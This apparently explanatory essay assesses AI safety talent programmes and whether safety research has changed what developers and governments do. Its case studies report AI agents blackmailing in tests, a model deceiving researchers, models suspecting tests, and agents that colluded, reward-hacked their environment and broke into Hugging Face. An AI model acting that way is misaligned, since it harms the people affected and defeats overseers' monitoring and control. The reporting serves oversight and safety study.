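| Factor | What it measures | Values in the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Chance of reaching each job, times the job's value | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
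| Ability | Research ability against the average in machine learning | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students |
| Relevance | Value of the topic against adversarial robustness | 0 for unrelated work, 10 for finding hidden triggers in models |
| Productivity | Output against the person's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Discount | Loss of value for each year of delay | 20% |

The simplest published example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from two years after the programme until year 60. The programme would lead them to study adversarial robustness instead of a topic irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), and the group adds 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

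That example leaves out discounting. At a discount rate of 20% a year, 58 years of work starting two years from now are worth only about 2.9 years of work today, and the programme's score falls from 58 to 2.9.

The next table shows how the scores of four student programmes change as the modellers add each group of factors. Atlas was a ten-day programme for secondary-school students, and MLSS was the Center's own summer course, since discontinued. The stipends paid undergraduates to do safety research.

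| Programme (cost) | Number of participants only | Plus career chances | Plus ability and relevance | Plus productivity, staying in AI and discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas ($9 million) | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS ($330,000) | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University group ($350,000) | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends ($50,000) | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

All figures are QARYs per million dollars. The stipends do best because they are cheap and go to students who already have a research opportunity. Atlas does worst mainly because each place cost so much.

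A companion set of models covers events for people who already do research, and most of these score far higher. The estimates are 390 QARYs per million dollars for a prize for detecting hidden triggers, 3,300 for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, and 29,000 for a social event there. The social cost $5,200, or about $15 a head, and the modellers assumed that it shifted each guest's later research very slightly towards safety. One reader who went through the code was surprised that a single social could be worth half a research year per guest. Nobody could spend a million dollars on such socials, because the conference has only so many researchers to invite.

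The comparison between students and professionals depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose one programme produces a year of research now and another produces five years of research eight years from now, roughly when today's older undergraduates would finish a PhD. At a 20% annual discount rate, the five later years are worth 0.84 of a year today, slightly less than the first programme's output. At 10% they are worth 2.2 years, and at 30% only 0.29. Among the student programmes, the university group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones, because it includes PhD students who will produce research soon.

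The modellers chose a discount rate of 20% for later research, though they also thought 30% plausible, because new research topics often grow exponentially and early work does more to shape them. Others would prefer later research because it can study better AI models. But even a 20% rate may overvalue students' future work if AI soon takes over the research. In the simple example, 64% of the discounted value comes more than four years after the programme.

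### The trouble with the inputs

The modellers also estimated what the same money would achieve if it paid researchers directly. They estimated that a year of a talented scientist's work on hidden triggers, costing $500,000, would produce 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), and that five years of a PhD student's work would produce 8.7. One commenter could not see how funding one person for a year could produce 84 years of research.

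The modellers assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A year of that work is worth 100 QARYs, or 84 after discounting within the year. The student's figure starts from the same 100 QARYs a year, but the student counts as a tenth of a scientist and works at about half of peak productivity for five years, and discounting removes about half the value of that work. Multiplying these gives 12.5 QARYs, and more exact inputs reduce it to 8.7.

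How the programmes compare with paying a scientist depends on how able that scientist is assumed to be. If the scientist were average, the baseline would fall from 170 QARYs per million dollars to 17. The Center's summer course, at 19, would then be slightly better than the baseline instead of nine times worse.

Most of the inputs are guesses that the modellers made "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. They had not discussed the Atlas figures with Atlas's main organisers, who were too busy. Another commenter asked which inputs came from evidence such as feedback surveys and which were the Center's own views. Relevance is the most contentious input, and the modellers acknowledge that switching between two plausible opinions about it could change a result a thousandfold. The QARY also counts only research, so a graduate who became an excellent government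 adviser would score zero.

The modellers also guessed what participants would have done without the programme. Their models help estimate how much a given change in someone's career is worth, but the modellers had to assume the change itself. For later evaluations, they recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

### Following up AI Safety Camp

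AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small online teams that work part-time on a research project. Its organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess it, and Holton and Yagudin published the results in January 2024. Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, but Holton investigated independently.

A survey of participants from all the camps received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. People with strongly positive or negative views are the most likely to answer a survey, so the evaluation also traced the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps, whether or not they had replied.

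| Sign that the camp changed someone's career | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Published on AI afterwards but not before | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| The same, if nobody who ignored the survey would have said so | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

The publications exclude work from the camp itself. Holton and Yagudin thought the most reasonable estimate was that 7.9% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp, and they were 70% confident that the share was between 5% and 10%. If a camp of 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, each additional researcher costs $6,000 to $60,000, with $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. By comparison, grants to individuals who wanted to learn safety research cost about $53,000 a year each.

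With only eight people out of 101, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from 4% to 15%. If the 1.6% figure were right, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000 per researcher. Nobody knows how many of the eight would have published anyway. They had all sought out a camp on AI safety, as Holton and Yagudin point out, and there was no comparison group of similar people who hadn't attended.

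In the comments, Arb tried converting its result into QARYs. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted years of work, a million dollars buys about 333 QARYs, close to the score for undergraduate stipends. Another commenter objected that ten discounted years is impossible at the Center's 20% rate, under which even an endless career is worth only five. In the Center's models, an engineer also counts as only a tenth of a scientist. Arb then discounted ten years of work to 4.5 and assumed that only half the recruits became scientists, which reduced the result to 75. A three-year delay before they started would halve it again, to about 37.

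That is a ninefold fall, with no change in the evidence about the camp. If the full range of costs were used instead of $30,000, the last figure would range from about 19 to 190, which covers everything from the Center's summer course to its highly paid scientist.

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to judging his own programme by how many new researchers it creates. He said much of its benefit comes from helping people become competent sooner when they might have entered the field anyway. At a 20% annual discount rate, a full career starting today is worth about 4.5 years of present work, and starting that career a year earlier is worth 0.9, or a fifth as much. If human research stops mattering after three years, a new researcher adds three years and a one-year head start adds one. Speeding people up is therefore relatively more valuable the sooner transformative AI arrives, but it still adds much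 less per graduate than producing a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field.

### What the programmes publish

Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) audits 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes.

| Practice | Programmes, out of 17 |
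| --- | --- |
| Published a comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Chose its measures of success before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of its survey | 2 |
| Published caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

Training programmes report placement rates, some of them high, but these figures can't be compared with one another and don't show how many alumni would have found such work anyway. A programme that took only people who already had job offers could report 100%. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but the figure appears only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for European AI policy, gives 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles"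 within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it followed.

MATS publishes more evidence about its own effect than most training programmes. *MATS alumni impact analysis* (October 2024) reports that 10% of alumni said the fellowship brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also quotes a finding that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 46% of alumni replied to the survey, so if none of the others would have given that answer, the share of all alumni would be 36%. The "possibly" answers are weak evidence in any case. Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, because people that keen would probably have found another way into the field.

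A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. In the most recent cohort, 94% report working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier developer, so either the categories overlap or the responses were miscoded. The publication figures are easier to interpret, but they favour older cohorts, which have had more time to publish. All 6 respondents from one 2024 cohort had published something since the fellowship, compared with a third of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

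When asked how the fellowship had helped, 32 alumni named research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV may only move someone ahead of an equally good candidate, without making the field larger. That could still be useful, because a trusted programme saves employers the work of finding and assessing people.

As Thomas-Walters points out, a placement adds a person to the field only if the graduate would not have entered it without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If a programme places 100 people, 40 of whom would otherwise have worked outside the field, and equally good candidates would have filled half of those 40 jobs, the field gains 20 people. The second condition matters most for junior research jobs, which already attract many qualified applicants. No programme in the audit had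 published anything on whether its placements met that condition.

Whether someone else would have filled a graduate's job matters less when graduates create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he founded, would not exist without MATS. He had already been preparing for a career in AI safety for years, so MATS was not why he became a safety researcher, but it gave him time to develop a research agenda and meet his first colleagues. A count of placements would include only his job, not those of the people Apollo has hired since.

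Thomas-Walters also found that the richest programmes tended to share the fewest details. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. He added that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in depth several times without publishing the results, so funders may know more than the public. ML4Good, which runs training camps, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate and a cost per outcome, and ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

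### Coefficient Giving's survey

The most widely quoted evidence that field-building works is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which 60% of 329 people credited a programme it funds with influencing them. Asya Bergal, whose team ran the survey, reports that respondents listed their influences in their own words before seeing any suggestions. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%, effective altruism conferences with 12% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing with 11%.

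The survey did not include people who attended a programme and then did something else. Suppose 500 students who already want to work on AI safety join a university group to meet others like them, and 200 later enter the field. Most of the 200 might name the group as a major influence, and it might have shaped their choices, even if all of them would have entered the field without it. A figure of 60% is therefore compatible with a large effect or almost none.

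Respondents were also explaining decisions they had made years earlier, and a retreat or a helpful phone call is easier to remember than a gradual change of mind. Bergal adds that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was studying, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had that funder's grantees in mind. The team tries to correct for this when it uses the data.

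The results are also a poor guide to current spending. They mainly cover influences from 2020 to 2022, when today's big fellowships were small or didn't exist, and only six people mentioned MATS. They are much more informative about university groups than about the programmes that now train thousands.

Some of the personal accounts that Bergal collected are more persuasive than the percentages. Neel Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a trading firm's offer. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore safety work without first being certain about it, and introduced him to people doing it. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker, thinks he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway, but much more slowly. Bergal picked these people because they were doing well, so their accounts show that programmes can change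 or speed up a career, but not how often they do.

### The study nobody has run

Programmes already hold most of the data for a better test of what they add. They score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Applicants who just missed a place should be very similar to those who just got one, so a later difference between the two groups would probably be due to the programme. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study research grants and start-up accelerators.

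Thomas-Walters proposes checking which applicants are working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. Much of this information is on LinkedIn, so the study would not depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. Programmes would, however, need consent or another legal basis for using old applications. She and several commenters also want evaluators to publish their definitions and methods before seeing results, because otherwise a programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the results were favourable.

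Scores near the cutoff seem to be mostly noise. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection and found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test that helped people get in were unrelated to how well they did afterwards.

MATS would still be a difficult place to run the study. In its summer 2026 round, about 600 of 2,200 applicants passed a numerical cutoff, but mentors made the final choices from their own ranked lists. Applicants just above the cutoff had almost no chance of a place, so comparing them with those just below it would not measure the programme's effect. The best comparison would be between the lowest-ranked people who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of applicants had applied before. Some rejected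 applicants will get in later and others will join a rival fellowship, so the study would measure the benefit of getting into MATS this time, compared with whatever applicants do after being turned down.

Small cohorts are a more serious obstacle. The table gives the smallest effect that a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting, if about half of each group ended up in the field. A regression discontinuity study would need more people to detect the same effect.

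| People in each group | Smallest effect likely to show up |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | 26 percentage points |
| 120 | 18 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 600 | 8 points |

A study of one round of MATS could therefore detect only a very large effect, which is why Thomas-Walters would pool data from several programmes. Even pooling might not be enough for online courses. In 80,000 Hours' multiplier calculation, BlueDot was responsible for about 100 careers among 7,000 students, an average effect of 1.4 percentage points. Detecting an effect that small would take about 9,000 people in each group, more than BlueDot had taught at the time. But 100 extra careers would be an excellent return for a team of seven, so a study that found no clear effect would rule out the largest effects claimed for such a course without showing that the course was a waste of money.

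Some critics would go further and admit applicants by lottery. Kidd objects that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that results take 6 to 18 months, and that the field can't accept a weaker cohort when it has perhaps only a few years left. His objection is strong against a lottery among all good applicants but much weaker if the lottery is limited to borderline applicants whom the mentors can barely tell apart, since choosing among them at random would leave the cohort almost as strong. One commenter suggested giving applicants who lost the lottery a certificate saying they had qualified. That would be fairer, but it would also give them part of what alumni value about MATS, a stronger CV, and so make the programme look less effective.

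Both designs measure the effect on borderline applicants only. A commenter from ML4Good said its camps take about 15 people but exist mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know the effect on borderline applicants. Deciding whether the programme should exist would also take evidence about the best applicants, and only a lottery that sometimes turned them away could provide clean evidence of that kind.

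Even a perfect lottery could overstate how much a programme grows the field if jobs are scarce. Suppose 100 winners and 100 losers compete for the same 100 jobs. Without the programme, each group would get 50. If the programme helps the winners get 70, the losers get only 30, and the measured effect is 40 percentage points even though the field has gained no one. To rule this out, researchers would also have to ask employers, each time they hired a graduate, whom they would otherwise have hired.

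## Whether safety research has changed what developers and governments do

Even if a fellowship adds someone to the field, that person lowers the risk only when a developer or government acts on their work. Nobody tracks whether that happens the way programmes track job placements, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. Four from 2026 are unusually well documented: a training method that a company adopted, tests that stopped a release, a campaign to slow development, and a failure that employees had warned about.

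### A cure for blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI agents in fictional dilemmas. An agent might learn from office emails that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, sometimes resorted to blackmail.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company dealt with this. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk. When it acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. One clue was that the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

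Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each version took the unethical option in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, which are word fragments.

| Extra training | Size, in tokens | Unethical choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
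| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behaviour helped much less than examples that also gave the reasons. The advice set matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the users faced the dilemmas in it and the model only gave advice. A Claude model had rewritten each answer in that set to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

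Anthropic has used these techniques in every Claude model since Opus 4.5. It had trained an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, directly on dilemmas like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Judged by the blackmail score alone, the two methods would have looked equally good.

It is less clear how widely the better method works. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found a hint of this when even Opus 4.5 gave different answers depending on whether they asked what Claude believed or what the model itself believed, as if it had learned a role without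 fully taking it on. They also don't expect the method to stop a model from cheating if its other training rewards cheating. Lindsey's account and theirs are compatible, because a method can work on every test a company has and still fail in situations that nobody has thought to test.

A smaller field would probably have produced this method too. The paper has 11 authors, all of the models belong to Anthropic, and a company that wants to sell AI agents has a reason to stop them from blackmailing people. Outsiders could have tried similar training on open models, but they couldn't have applied it to Claude. More researchers might have helped most with finding out where the training stops working, which remains unsolved.

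### Whether methods spread between companies

Kutasov and colleagues hope other leading developers will apply similar techniques. They warn that details of Anthropic's training systems may matter in ways they haven't documented, and that other companies' models may respond differently.

Broad ideas seem to spread. Irving told Reed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely on some mixture of character training, close monitoring and "scalable oversight", in which models help supervise other models. But he added that the companies have chosen quite different technical approaches to character training and to safeguards. This variety makes one hidden flaw less likely to affect every company, but it also means that a discovery at one company may need a good deal of work before another can use it.

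Secrecy makes it hard to observe whether developers adopt safety research. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* publicly describes methods such as storing dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model so that developers can switch it off. A rival could copy this method without telling anyone. If its models then behaved better, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had copied the method, invented its own or changed something else. Training on human feedback did spread widely, but it helped to sell products, so its spread is weak evidence of whether developers adopt safeguards that don't.

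Tests are easier to apply across companies than training methods, because researchers can run them on any model they can use. Anthropic's researchers ran the blackmail test on competitors' models without the competitors having to adopt anything. They have since published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A researcher outside the companies may therefore have more influence by exposing a fault in five companies' models than by developing a fix that each company would have to implement itself.

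### Tests that stopped a release

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

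This is as clear an example as exists of a test changing a company's decision, though OpenAI gave up little by shelving the model. It had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in when the tests took place. Three months earlier, its staff had seen a warning about agents getting out of hand and let the evaluation continue. Better tests may explain part of the difference in OpenAI's response, but so may the worse consequences it would have faced for ignoring them.

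The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, traces the Trump administration's policy on advanced models to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. In June the administration issued an executive order. It also applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

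The export controls were binding, and they show that a government can remove a model quickly when it wants to. They are weaker evidence that safety research influences governments, because hacking is a familiar national security problem that officials could worry about without a theory of misaligned AI. Politics may also have played a part, since some of Trump's supporters had come to hate Amodei. The restriction didn't last, and Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model by November.

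Most government testing of AI models depends on developers agreeing to it. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, signed agreements that let it evaluate companies' models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly removed as head of CAISI after four days. Putting technically trained people into government achieves little if they don't stay long enough to use what they know.

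In August the administration completed a wider voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. The secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking what result, if any, would lead officials to object to a release.

The UK AI Security Institute's influence has been less visible. Irving, its former chief scientist, told Reed that it has already strengthened the companies' safeguards by being an independent voice and source of research. He is judging his own former organisation, but the claim is plausible because fixing a weakness that a tester has found costs a company much less than cancelling a model. Irving also calls the Institute the largest source of government research capacity on AI safety. The size of the field matters more directly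 here than it did for the blackmail method, because a government can't test models without people who know how.

### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-staffed institute may struggle to interpret a good result on an alignment evaluation if the model considered that it might be in one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases.

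Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 5% of test runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. The table shows how its suspicions affect the testers' chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Runs in which the model suspects a test | Chance that 100 runs reveal the danger | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 90 |
| 50% | 92% | 182 |
| 96% | 18% | About 2,300 |

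The example is a worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or may behave the same way regardless. If it is just as suspicious when it works for real customers, its good behaviour will carry over to them. The danger comes from a difference in suspicion between the laboratory and ordinary use, so testers need to know how often the model suspects a test in each.

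A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a bad result much less than a good one. A model that lies to researchers while it may suspect they are watching has still lied, so OpenAI had good reason to act on what it saw in GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests therefore remain useful for stopping a release, but a pass becomes less reliable as grounds for approving one.

Tests can also become less reliable once descriptions of them appear in training data. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. Newer models may have, so evaluators have to continue writing new scenarios and preferably keep some secret.

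### Who has agreed to slow down

In 2026 many people inside AI companies said publicly that development was going too fast. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

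Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, contains more definite proposals. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the field has grown for another year at the earlier rate of 21%, it has about 750 technical staff, and each wait would give them time for another 120 to 185 researcher-years of work.

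None of this obliges anyone to act. The closest thing to an agreement by early December was the White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. The one-page accord includes controls such as outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

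| Step in 2026 | Legally binding | Effect on the speed of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls on Fable and Mythos, June | Yes | Stopped public access to two models for a time |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No | Asked for tools to control the pace |
| EU enforcement powers, August | Yes | Can keep a model off the European market |
| White House Accord, September | No | None stated |
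| Amodei's proposals, November | No | Would add a wait between generations of models |

The EU's powers are the most durable of these. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion might treat a €1.5 billion fine as a cost of competing, but losing European customers would probably hurt it more.

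Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, Europe can control which models companies sell there but has little power over testing, when these accidents happened.

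Competition may explain why company heads ask for a slowdown but carry on, and Gan's model of the race gives a way to measure that pressure. At racing speed, another month of delay would lower the total hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. Without a prize for arriving first, a company would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, less than a tenth as much. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. But they show how an executive could sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to slow down alone. When a single company holds back in the model, its rivals slow down only partly, which gives the world much less protection than the same limit on everyone would.

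Irving is more critical. He told Reed that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could substantially slow AI if they agreed to, but that the company heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things". On either account, another paper showing that the danger is real would not be enough, because the people in charge already say it is.

Research may have helped bring them to that point. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The same tests therefore served both to persuade officials and to improve Claude. Still, Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of actual safety failures, and it seems unlikely that six companies would have gone to the White House because of a fictional scenario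 alone.

The July letter might have had far fewer signatures if the field had been smaller. About three times as many people signed it as Olson counted working full-time on safety at leading companies, so most signatories probably do other work. Concern has spread beyond the safety teams. Nobody has asked the signatories what made them concerned, but some may have taken a course or belonged to a university group, and others may have seen what their own models could do.

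### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

The Hugging Face incident is the best case for distinguishing safety problems that have no solution from those whose solution went unused. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI began a large evaluation of hacking skills on 8 July and meant to keep every agent isolated. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

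Some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Months before the break-in, two employees emailed executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

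OpenAI also had warnings about these particular systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes two. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

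OpenAI already had tools that could have helped. It later ran its automatic review system on records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to CyberScoop. It also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

There was a reason to leave out some safeguards, because a test of hacking skill is supposed to reveal the most a model can do, and instructions to behave well would hide that. But this doesn't justify weak monitoring or poor isolation, since improving them wouldn't have made the agents look less capable. The June decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now, since the same staff may have had many harmless alerts to deal with, though the number isn't known. The warning in May and the employees'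 emails are harder to excuse.

Better use of existing knowledge would therefore probably have prevented this break-in, or at least cut it short, but it would not have explained why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, a form of the reward hacking that researchers had described ten years earlier. It was less expected that so many agents would organise themselves. One of the outside investigators calls the break-in an "absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

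METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Both are open research questions. Good isolation can contain agents that nobody understands only while they lack the ability to get around it. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own systems had gone rogue.

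METR's investigation also shows how much outside evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates and questions they could cover, and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. It could also remove confidential information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

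OpenAI cooperated with METR and twice invited it back to see more data. But METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from letting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some judgements during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Public authorities depend less on being invited. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

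A smaller field would have made the most visible difference in this case. Redwood depends heavily on philanthropy, and very few people outside the companies could have made sense of the transcripts within weeks. Without those people, the public would have had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's account of its own failure. But they didn't prevent the break-in, and nothing they wrote could compel the company to change.

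### Knowledge, staff, incentives and authority

In each case something different stood between the research and a safer outcome.

| Case | What people already had | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training against blackmail | A cheap method that the developer wanted | Knowledge of where it fails |
| Testing before release | Tests that can reveal serious faults | Staff to write new tests, and authority to act on them |
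| Slowing development | Public support from leading executives | Incentives to race, and no authority over every company |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Warnings and monitoring tools | Incentives to meet release dates |

Another hundred people looking for training methods would have helped with the first row but done little for the other three. Another hundred evaluators would have helped with the second if companies had let them in. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives already knew enough, but they needed a manager who would listen or someone outside the company with the power to stop the test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's president and its head of information security made many everyday security decisions, while the chief executive was not deeply involved.

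These cases probably make incentives look more important, and knowledge less important, than they are. Leaked emails can show that a company ignored a warning, but there are no such emails when nobody has invented the method that would have prevented a disaster. Today's accidents also involve models that people can still shut down and study. With much more capable systems, a company might do everything its researchers advised and still fail because the researchers didn't know enough.

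The limit can also change quickly. According to the same Chinese account, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced model after the break-in and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at that time. For a few weeks, a leading developer was willing to give up speed for safety. The safety work it could do in those weeks depended on the methods, tests and trained people that already existed.
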